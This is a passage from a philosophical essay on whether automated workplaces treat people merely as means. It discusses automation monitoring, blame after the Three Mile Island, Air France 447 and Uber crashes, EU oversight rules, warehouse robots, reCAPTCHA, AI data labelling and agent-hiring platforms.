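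Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Above all, the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and now the company wants the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the decisions as fast as the computer makes them. At most she can judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job, it is unclear what she should judge by.

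She was writing about safety and efficiency and did not accuse anyone of using operators merely as means, but she also saw what the work is like for them. She called it "very boring but very responsible" and wrote that it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. One anecdote proves little, but these operators were giving themselves more work. In Hubig's terms, they were taking back the choice of means, while the plant went on making the same product.

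Hernández-Ramírez (2020), in *The Meaning of 'Good Design' in the Age of Smart Automation*, connects the tasks that Bainbridge says automation leaves to people with the philosopher Vilém Flusser's phrase that the human being "functions as the functionary of a function". The phrase suits Bainbridge's operator less well than it suits a clerk who retypes forms so that software can read them, because the operator is there to handle exactly the situations that no function covers. Bainbridge called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

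Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, giving them practice on simulators, and making the computer decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A firm that did all this would give its operators much more to decide but no say in what the plant is for, so it would answer only part of the objection. It would also have to spend money on training where the need is least visible, since she thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the most of it.

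### The person nearest the accident

An operator who had little control over an accident may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people go on thinking that the machine is sound and that its operator was at fault.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators relied on other instruments, concluded that there was too much water, and switched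 off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But she criticises newspapers and official reports for concentrating on them and paying less attention to the people who had designed the control room or decided how to maintain the plant.

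Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stopped producing enough lift. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The authorities had certified the autopilot on the basis that it would hand over to a pilot in certain conditions. It did so, and by that standard it had not failed. She argues that this left the pilots as the only part that could be said to have malfunctioned.

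Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the public heard about this, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

Elish allows that a moral crumple zone can form by accident, which matters for the attribution premise. On Kerstein's definition, a manufacturer that benefits when reporters blame a pilot is not using the pilot, just as the runner is not using the stranger whose singing she enjoys. The pilot may well have suffered an injustice, but people can blame him unfairly without using him. He becomes a means only if somebody keeps him in his post partly so that he will take the blame for failures.

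### The liability servant

Criminal law can give people a reason to create such posts, as the criminal lawyers Susanne Beck and Simone Tiedau explain in a chapter on autonomous weapons in Richter and colleagues' collection. German courts can punish someone only for a human act, and on the prevailing view only if they can regard the result as that person's own work. That becomes harder as the machine does more. If software filters the information, picks the target and leaves a soldier to answer yes or no, Beck and Tiedau think it might make sense to treat the software like a third person whose intervention can break the link between an act and its result. But courts cannot punish software, so nobody would then answer for the death.

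Most people would find that intolerable, so they demand that a human make the final decision. Beck and Tiedau warn that if this person has no real control, the demand degrades them to a *Haftungsknecht*, roughly a liability servant.

The soldier who approves targets fits the attribution premise better than the conveyor worker does. The belt stops without her, whereas the weapon would work just as well without his approval. He keeps it in service by making it acceptable to lawyers and the public. If his superiors know he cannot really judge the targets, and put him there so that somebody can be held responsible, they are using him for a purpose they have probably not told him about. On Kleingeld's reading, he could not genuinely consent to it.

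In *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), Beck offers a rule of thumb for how much blame such a person deserves. The harder it is, psychologically or physically, for them to decide against the machine, the less the result is their doing. She mentions Facebook employees who had three seconds to judge whether a post was hate speech, without seeing its context, and an estimate that drivers need between 6 and 26 seconds to take back control of a largely automated car. She adds that if users remained liable for every mistake, they would have to check everything, which would defeat the purpose of the machine.

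Beck's rule concerns how the job is set up, so lazy people could not excuse themselves just by claiming that the machine was hard to contradict. She would still hold people responsible where they kept meaningful control, as would a moderator with an hour for each post and no quota.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, the combination of tasks Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier.

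The US National Transportation Safety Board issued a preliminary report two months later. According to Elish, it described how the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and how Uber had disabled software that might have braked automatically. The car was a modified Volvo whose built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake, but had not designed the system to alert her when braking was needed.

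In its 2019 final report, the Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that nearly always works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one before the crash.

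Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was not purely a liability servant, because she could have looked at the road, and the Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But her guilt does not show that the blame was fairly divided. Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and switched off the automatic braking that could have made up for a lapse. Uber also had an alternative. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after concluding that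 it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver at difficult moments.

The four questions give a mixed result. Vasquez's work served Uber's goal of developing self-driving cars. She could resign, though it is harder to know what would have happened if she had stayed and insisted on a second person in the car. She had little to decide except when to intervene. So the role premise is at least partly true of her. The attribution premise is more doubtful, because the investigators described Uber as neglecting its drivers and did not suggest that it had hired them to take the blame. If Uber believed that the drivers could prevent crashes, it was using them as a safety device, and they had agreed to that.

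### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act is meant to give overseers real control. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

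Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people cannot correct. Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag fraudulent claims, and a caseworker has to review each flag. She gets ninety a day, cannot see why the software chose them, and confirms nearly all of them. A claimant who complains is then told that a trained member of staff reviewed his case. Without the caseworker, the office would have had to defend the software itself, and might have been unable to do so.

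*Humanity in War?*, a 2024 article on autonomous weapons, similarly argues that if stress and time pressure on soldiers mean that the weapon decides in practice, the human decision is only "a cover". According to the article, operators are also under pressure to go along with the machine, because everybody expects them to and because an operator who overrules it knows that she will have to justify herself if the machine turns out to have been right.

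The same article reports a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that gives the human overseer three roles: preventing malfunctions, being legally accountable, and making the critical moral decisions. The caseworker who confirms ninety flags a day retains only the legal accountability.

Article 14 is better than a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process, because it specifies what the overseer must be able to do. But a company can supply a working override button to an office whose quotas make it almost impossible to use. Counting how often staff overrule the software would not show whether they are able to, since they might rarely do so because it is rarely wrong. The office could insert a few false flags to see whether anyone caught them, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often. Running the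 test in training would be safer, with staff given enough time on some days and the usual quota on others.

Even perfect compliance with Article 14 would not fully answer the objection. The article lets the caseworker reverse individual flags, but it gives her no say in whether the scoring continues, even if she thinks the office should not be scoring claimants at all.

### Engineers who review code

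Software engineers are moving into this kind of work as AI agents write a growing share of the code. Engineers increasingly direct and review the agents' work instead of writing every line themselves. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to people who monitor AI agents doing office work.

Bainbridge's point about skill seems to apply to code review. Engineers learn to recognise bad designs partly by having produced some, and most of today's reviewers learned by writing code. Her point about time applies less well. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the pilot thinks, but a change to a billing program can usually wait until tomorrow, so if a reviewer has four minutes for each change, her employer chose that limit. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not working against the clock.

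Whether a reviewer still sets ends depends on what she can reject and for what reasons. Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks an agent to reduce the number of missed appointments. The agent writes a program that sends patients reminders and takes them off the waiting list after two missed appointments. The code runs without errors, but the engineer deletes the second feature because the reminders were meant to get people treated. Although she wrote none of the program, she changed what it does based on her view of its purpose.

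Her colleague reviews a queue of changes from several agents. He sees a few files at a time, without the request that led to them, and his manager counts how many he approves in an hour. He would let the same feature through because it passes its tests. He does not set the end and has little choice of means. If patients later come to harm, the records will show that he approved the change, so he too may end up in Elish's crumple zone.

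The AI could write identical code for both, so it does not explain the difference between them. Even when engineers wrote everything by hand, managers often told them what to build, so engineers did not necessarily set the ends. Writing code gave them control over strategy and means. An engineer who now directs agents may lose much of her control over the means, but gain some influence over the end if her employer lets her decide what is worth building.

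### The pilot and the nurse

A pilot would probably resent being compared to a liability servant. Pilots also spend much of their time watching a machine, but most people regard theirs as one of the more responsible jobs there are. US federal rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Elish cites these words to show that responsibility has stayed with the pilot while much of the control has passed to the autopilot. But they also give the pilot authority. He can refuse to take off with a faulty sensor, or land at a different airport because a passenger is ill. (Elish does not want pilots to go back to flying by hand, and notes that automation has made air travel much safer.)

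A nurse who looks after a patient on an infusion pump is in a similar position. The pump controls the dose, and she responds to its alarms. She may also notice the patient turning grey before any reading changes, and stop the drug. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, even though their own procedures and automation would not work without it. If that is right, the pump is safe to use partly because of the nurse, so she is not a leftover from incomplete automation.

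Responsibility also has value on a Kantian view, because holding a person responsible treats her as someone who acts for reasons. Nobody blames a fuse for blowing, and a worker whom nobody would ever think of blaming might have more cause to feel like a component. The liability servant is wronged because others hold him responsible for a decision they never really let him make.

A title alone does not give someone a responsible office. The pilots of Flight 447 had all the authority the rules could give them, but they had too little practice and a cockpit they could not make sense of. Employers can also hand out titles easily, for instance by calling the man with the queue of code changes its "owner". A better test is what happens when the person says no. A pilot who refuses to take off with a faulty sensor may delay two hundred passengers and cost the airline a lot of money, and the airline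 is expected to accept the decision. The caseworker would hold a responsible office too if she could send back all ninety flags because nobody had explained them, and keep her job.

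## People whose work is fitted to what a system needs

Companies put caseworkers and test drivers beside a machine mainly in case it goes wrong. They need other people even when the machine is working properly, because some step in the process still requires a person, such as picking up a bottle of shampoo, reading a smudged word or judging which of two answers is more polite. The rest of the process usually determines when that step comes, how long it may take and what counts as doing it properly.

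### Picking for robots

In an older warehouse, a picker pulls a cart along the aisles and collects the goods customers have ordered. In many newer warehouses, she stands at a station while robots bring shelves to her. She takes out an item, the robot drives off, and another shelf is already waiting.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots, which spare workers the walking and the heaviest lifting, make the work safer only in part. (The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor that keeps speeding up.) The study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones that kept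 people off work, but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as strains that put people on lighter duties without a day's absence.

Burtch and colleagues expected both effects. Robots take over the most dangerous tasks, but people then work faster and make fewer kinds of movement. The researchers attribute the rise in minor injuries at least partly to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the rise was sharpest at busy times, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked with robots found the job less exhausting and often preferred it to the older kind. They also said that managers expected them to pick far more items, in some cases two or three times as many, and some described burning out or "zoning out".

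Other figures conflict. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report that put the rate of serious injuries in 2019 at 7.9 per 100 workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses, over 54% higher than in its others. Amazon replies that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost working time. These are raw rates for different years, and they do not separate the effect of the robots from the effects of other differences between the buildings. Part of the disagreement may also come from how "serious" is defined. Labour groups often apply the word to any injury that takes a worker off her normal duties, which would include many that Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe.

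Amazon could answer a complaint about strained wrists by slowing the robots down. A survey of the jobs gives a better idea of what objections would remain. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses belonging to one American retailer, which he calls Sigma. The workers did the same jobs with the same kinds of goods, but some warehouses used hand-pulled carts, some used conveyors and some used robots.

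Compared with workers in the cart warehouses, those in the robot warehouses reported having less authority to make decisions, using a narrower range of skills, getting less support from supervisors and colleagues, and feeling more alienated, by which Kowalski means estranged from their work and isolated at it. They did not find the work physically easier, although a full cart in the other warehouses can weigh hundreds of pounds. The pickers and restockers, who use the robots directly, reported less authority and more alienation than others in the same buildings. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials told Kowalski that a new picker could work with the robots after an hour's instruction, while the older methods took several weeks to learn. Marx described the same transfer of skill from worker to machine.

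However, Kowalski found no significant difference between robots and conveyors on any of his measures. People who stood at a station while robots brought them shelves reported heavier physical demands, less varied skills and more alienation than people who walked the aisles with a robot that carried the goods. He surveyed each warehouse only once, so he cannot prove that the technology caused the differences, but he found little sign that Sigma had put robots into warehouses where the jobs were already worse.

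Sigma set the end, or purpose, of the work in all of these warehouses, so a picker with a cart had no more say in it than the others. She did control her route, her pace and whether to stop for a chat. In Hubig's terms, the robots took away pickers' control over strategy and means, while Sigma still set the ends. Sigma's senior leaders also chose which warehouses got robots, and none of their criteria reflected what workers wanted.

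Refusing has probably become harder as well. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) explains that warehouse managers judge workers mainly by productivity figures, which they measure against data from a device each worker carries. A picker with a cart might work slowly for fifteen minutes when her back hurts and make up the time later, but a picker at one of Sigma's stations sees her rate change as she works. In robotic warehouses generally, mistakes that the robot records can lead to a talk with a manager. Amazon has denied that it sets quotas, but the US Senate HELP Committee investigated and called that denial false.

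### Scored by software

Being managed by software may also change how workers see one another. Armin Granulo, Sara Caprioli and two co-authors ran five studies with 3,153 people. In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (2024), they report that people whose managers use algorithms are less willing to help others because they come to regard other people more as objects.

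*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article for the TUM School of Management, describes the main experiments. The researchers began with a survey of transport and logistics workers, which found that those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues. Something other than the algorithms could have caused this, so the researchers then paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. Afterwards they asked all the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. The workers under the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so a company that measured only output would have missed the difference.

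In another study, the effect appeared when algorithms evaluated people's performance, but not when algorithms scheduled and planned the work. It persisted when a human manager did the evaluating with an algorithm's help. If this holds outside the experiment, the score an app gives a courier may affect how she treats other couriers more than the directions it gives her. In the survey, the effect was weaker among workers who regularly talked to each other, which suggests a possible remedy, but many pickers at robot stations stand too far apart to do that.

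The research gives employers a reason to worry that people whom software assesses as sources of output may start to see each other that way, even if nobody in charge does. But holding back advice is not the same as treating someone as a thing, and the research doesn't show that the company used the people under the algorithm more than the others. Both groups wrote the same slogans for the same customer and could refuse the job.

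### Reading words for a machine

Millions of people helped to digitise the archive of the New York Times while trying to do something else, such as open an email account or buy concert tickets. They did it by solving CAPTCHA puzzles. In an ordinary CAPTCHA, a visitor typed distorted characters that software could not read. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn and his team estimated that people spent hundreds of thousands of hours a day on these puzzles, and thought that time was wasted. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes how they turned the puzzle into a way of transcribing old books and newspapers.

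Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. When they disagree about a word, or produce something that is not in the dictionary, the system cuts the word out, distorts it further and shows it to a visitor. Because the correct reading is still unknown, this word cannot test whether the visitor is human. The system therefore adds a control word with a known answer and shows the two in random order. In one example, the programs could not read "morning", and the control word was "overlooks". A visitor who types "overlooks" correctly gets in, and the system records her other answer as a plausible reading of the unknown word.

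The system then counts each person's answer as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and accepts a reading that gets at least two and a half votes, such as those of two people and one program. If the first three people agree on a reading that neither program produced, the word becomes a control word for later visitors. If six people ask for a different word before any reading is accepted, the system discards the original as illegible.

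Von Ahn and colleagues call this human computation, which means having people do the steps of a computing process that software cannot. On a test of 24,080 words from the New York Times, the system made 216 errors, an accuracy of 99.1%, while a recognition program alone reached 83.5%. The professional typists whose corrected transcripts served as the standard had initially made 189 errors. In its first year the system used 1.2 billion solved puzzles to decipher 440 million words, the equivalent of more than 17,600 books. By then, matching its pace would have taken more than 1,500 full-time typists.

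Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and later replaced the words with a box to tick and, for some visitors, pictures to sort. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of this second version, estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on the two versions, worth $6.1 billion at the US minimum wage. The study describes this as an informal calculation that gives a lower bound. It is doubtful that theigure is a lower bound, because it assumes 100 million puzzles a day in every year from 2009, while people solved 1.2 billion in reCAPTCHA's first year, or about three million a day. The estimate also includes time that people would have spent anyway, since von Ahn and colleagues found that visitors took about 13 seconds to type two English words, the same as for the random letters the words replaced.

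### A purpose that users did not know

The time matters less to the objection than what people knew. Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, wrote that most of the millions of people who were transcribing books had no idea that they were doing it. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) observes that users wanted to reach whatever lay behind the puzzle. Von Ahn's team did not keep the project secret. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, announced it in 2007, though few users read university announcements. The team also reports that some users complained less about the new puzzles because they liked helping to preserve old texts.

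A woman in Massachusetts who had typed the two words of a CAPTCHA to open a Gmail account sued Google, arguing that it had obtained free labour by implying that the whole puzzle was for security. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case. The woman had not claimed that she would have refused if she had known, and Corley did not think a reasonable consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds' typing. Corley also counted the free email account and improvements to services such as Google Maps as benefits. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a law blog post, reports that Corley asked the woman's lawyer whether she would have refused, that he could not say, and that Corley thought a yes would defy common sense.

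She was probably right about that, and it may well be the correct question for a claim to damages, but whether the user consented is a different question. A man who borrows his neighbour's ladder while she is on holiday may be right that she would have lent it to him, but he has not asked her. On Kleingeld's reading, most of reCAPTCHA's users did not genuinely consent, because they did not know about the transcription. O'Neill's reading gives a similar result. A user could give up the email account, but she could not refuse the transcription alone, because she did not know that it was happening or which of the two words it involved.

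reCAPTCHA is therefore a clear case of using people for a purpose they have not accepted. But it is about the weakest example there is of people serving a machine instead of setting their own ends. The user came to the website for her own purpose, spent 13 seconds on the puzzle and moved on. The total number of hours, whatever it is, does not change this, since no single person lost them. One line of text under the puzzle would have told her what the second word was for, and a button could have let her skip it. The designers' failure to add these is a little worse because doing so would have been so easy.

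The second purpose may no longer apply. In *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (2026), a Google employee who signs as Sheik announced that from 2 April 2026 the company would use reCAPTCHA data only to run the service and keep it secure.

### Working for an unnamed client

Many people are now paid to do what reCAPTCHA's users did without noticing. AI models learn partly from examples that people have labelled, written or graded, and AI companies buy these examples through specialised suppliers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a woman it calls Katya. After AI had automated much of her marketing work, she joined a project at Mercor, one of the suppliers, where several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, composed ideal answers and listed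 in detail what made them ideal.

Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose AI she was training or what the project was for. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. She enjoyed the work, thought the pay was good and said it felt like having a real job. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her another project, and she accepted at once. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

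Unlike the reCAPTCHA user, Katya knew that she had not been told everything. People can reasonably accept work on those terms. A typist at a ministry may agree to copy papers without asking what they are for, and a translator may work for an anonymous client. But accepting such work is safe only for someone who can stop if she learns something she dislikes. Katya had little chance of learning anything, and she needed the money for a deposit on a flat. She had suspected that the client was building a system to write the sort of marketing copy she used to write, and she took the job anyway. But if the system was meant to trick elderly people out of their savings, she had not agreed to that, just as the game's tester had not agreed to promote gambling.

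She had far more to decide than a picker does. The client was paying for her judgement of what makes an answer good, and no machine set the pace of her writing. This hardly seems like the work of a component, even though other people decided what to do with the results.

Conditions vary widely between workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December 2026, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. It is not clear from these rates how many hours people get. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity list low wages, unpaid training, waiting for tasks and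 unclear standards among the complaints of American data workers, but add that workers value the flexibility. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on Kenyans who do underpaid labelling and content moderation and have formed an association to fight for better terms. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes similar conditions, and SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) blames the large technology companies at the top of the supply chain.

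### Exploitation

Most of these complaints are about exploitation, which here means taking an unfair share of what an arrangement produces. Suppose a car slides into a ditch in the snow, and the only passer-by, a farmer with a tractor, asks $2,000 to pull it out. The driver is better off paying than freezing, and she knows what she is agreeing to and why. The farmer still exploits her, because he bases the price on her desperation rather than on his ten minutes of work.

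Exploitation and instrumentalisation can each occur without the other. Imagine a lawyer who earns $300 an hour grading answers for a client nobody will name. He is well paid, but he serves a purpose he knows nothing about, and doubling his fee would not resolve that complaint. Now imagine a radiographer in Nairobi who earns $2 an hour labelling X-rays for a tuberculosis programme that she understands and believes in. She has made its purpose her own, but somebody is keeping most of the value of her work, and paying her properly would resolve her complaint.

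A fair share is harder to define. Mercor reached a valuation of $10 billion and its three founders became billionaires, while Katya could not plan a month ahead. But a large gap in gains does not prove unfairness, as the law blog says about Google and its users, because the two sides of an exchange rarely benefit equally. A better sign of unfairness would be a buyer taking advantage of people who cannot hold out for more. The two wrongs can make each other worse. Someone who needs tonight's work to pay the rent will not ask whom it is for, and a supplier that knows this has little reason to tell her.

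### AI agents that hire people

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. People list their skills and hourly rates. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can search the profiles and message someone directly, or post a task with a budget and wait for applications. The person is paid in cryptocurrency after doing the job. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* takes its title from a name for the people hired. The agents may handle the payment, but they have no income, so the money has to come from whoever runs them.

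Far more people seem to have signed up to RentAHuman than have found work there. Early on, the site claimed over 70,000 registrations, but Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied to collect a parcel for $40, but the job still went undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suspected that the site was a joke. The site has since claimed more than 500,000 registrations, but heise online notes that humans write some of the requests and that others look like publicity stunts.

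The company has become more serious about its plans. Rentahuman, as it now writes its name, says it has organised people to photograph the insides of shops, to help run a laundromat that an AI manages, and to record themselves doing household chores so that robots can learn from the recordings. Recording chores is data work arranged through an agent. The customer is a robotics company, and the person folding towels in front of a camera serves that company's end, much as Katya served her client's.

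For now it would be odd to call these people instruments of a machine. They set their own rates, hardly anyone can depend on the income, and they can ignore requests they dislike. But the agent does make it harder to find out what a task is for. Suppose an agent offers someone $30 to photograph the front of a house and note when the lights go out. The request could come from an estate agent or a burglar. If a person had hired the worker, the worker could ask about the purpose and judge the answer by that person's face or reputation. The agent may have only the instruction to get the photographs, in which case it could give a long, polite answer without having any more information than the worker.

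### The four questions applied

| Person | What end does the activity serve? | Who set it? | Can the person refuse at bearable cost? | What is left to decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picker at a robot station | Getting orders to customers | The retailer | Only if she can afford to leave, since slowing down shows in her figures | Very little |
| Slogan writer whom an algorithm evaluates | Advertising vans | The rental company | Yes, by turning down the task | The wording of the slogan |
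| reCAPTCHA user | Opening an account, and transcribing a text | The user set the first, the system's makers the second | Not the transcription alone | Nothing |
| Data worker such as Katya | Improving an unnamed client's AI | The client | Depends on her savings and other offers | What a good answer is, within the client's rules |
| Person whom an AI agent hires | Whatever the agent's owner wants | The owner | Yes, while few people rely on the income | How to carry out the errand |

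The role premise is most plausibly true of the picker, but she knows what her work is for. The reCAPTCHA user knew the least about the purpose of the work but also had the least to lose. The objector's best single example of both faults would be a data worker who has no savings, labels thousands of images a day at a set speed and never learns who wants them. Some labelling jobs may well be like that, though Katya's was not.

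### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates some of this work. It covers companies that organise paid work for customers and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The Directive applies to online work as well as to work done in person, such as food delivery. It covers anyone who does such work inside the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it could protect a labeller in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi.

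A platform must tell people that it uses these systems, what it monitors and the main factors in its decisions, including how their own behaviour affects those decisions. It may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them when they are not working or offering to work. Only a human being may decide to close or suspend an account. The platform must then give written reasons, and if the person asks for a review, it has two weeks to reply. At least every two years, it must work with people's representatives to assess how its automated decisions affect them.

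The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. On paper, that gives them what the welfare caseworker lacked. The Directive also makes it easier for people to show that they are employees rather than independent contractors. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls them, the law presumes that it employs them unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment status matters because only employees are protected by a further rule that forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

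A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass. If a government has not passed them, a courier usually cannot rely on the Directive itself in a dispute with a private company.

Once in force, the Directive should help workers most when they refuse a task. A courier who turns down an order could find out whether this makes her less likely to get the next one, and no program could remove her from the platform for it. She would still have no say in whether the ill customer gets his dinner before the impatient one. These rules don't help the picker, because a retailer that runs its own warehouse is not a platform, even if its robots monitor her closely. A labeller in Katya's position would be entitled to know how the platform scores her answers, but not whose AI she is training.

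## Whether people and machines can cooperate

A manager might tell the picker at a robot station that she and the robots are a team. Manufacturers already use the name "cobots", short for collaborative robots, for robots that can work beside people without a safety fence. If such language were accurate, the objection would seem weaker, because partners take account of each other's aims, as the players in a string quartet do, and are not means of keeping each other going.

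### What partners do

Two people can paint the same house without cooperating, if neither knows or cares what the other is doing. The American philosopher Michael Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, uses this example to ask what more cooperation takes. His answer has three parts, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises:

- *Mutual responsiveness.* Each person adjusts what she does and intends to what the other does and intends.
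- *Commitment to the joint activity.* Each intends that they do it together.
- *Commitment to mutual support.* Each is prepared to help the other play her part, at least in some circumstances.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) explains the commitments with the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they get there partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their plans fit together, and gives up the trip if the other does, other things being equal. All this is more or less common knowledge between them. These intentions also make each ready to help the other. Because each intends that the other take part, each has a reason to carry luggage the other can't manage.

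The travellers can have different reasons for going, such as seeing a sister or hearing a concert. Cooperation in this sense therefore doesn't require a shared ultimate purpose, and a worker could cooperate with a firm while caring about her wage and not its parcels. But one person may still be using the other. Bratman leaves open what partners owe each other when one has coerced or deceived the other into taking part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* suggests that a sufficiently manipulative motive, such as joining in to gain control over the other person, might mean that they aren't really sharing the activity.

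### A worker and a robot arm

Suppose a worker assembles water pumps with a robot arm. The arm lifts a twelve-kilogram casing off a pallet and holds it in front of her. She presses in a rubber seal, fits the cover and tightens six bolts, and after each bolt the arm turns the casing so that the next one faces her. The arm slows down when a camera detects her hands close to it, and it stops if it touches her.

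The worker and the arm are fairly responsive to each other. If she starts with a different bolt, the arm turns the casing the other way, and she keeps her hands clear as it moves. Software might predict which bolt she is reaching for from the angle of her wrist. Responsiveness between people goes further, because each knows that the other is trying to respond to her. The worker has no such knowledge about the arm, but for most of the shift this doesn't affect the work on the pumps.

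Commitment is harder to find. The arm carries on until the order is complete or somebody stops it, and it would also turn the casing for a dummy whose hands triggered the camera in the right sequence. It has no intention that *they* build a pump. The worker may have none either, if she is thinking only about the end of her shift. The Encyclopedia describes a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. He does his research and teaches his classes but doesn't care about the race. He doesn't share that project, yet it is hard to see how anyone has wronged him, so a lack of shared commitment can't be what is wrong with the worker's job.

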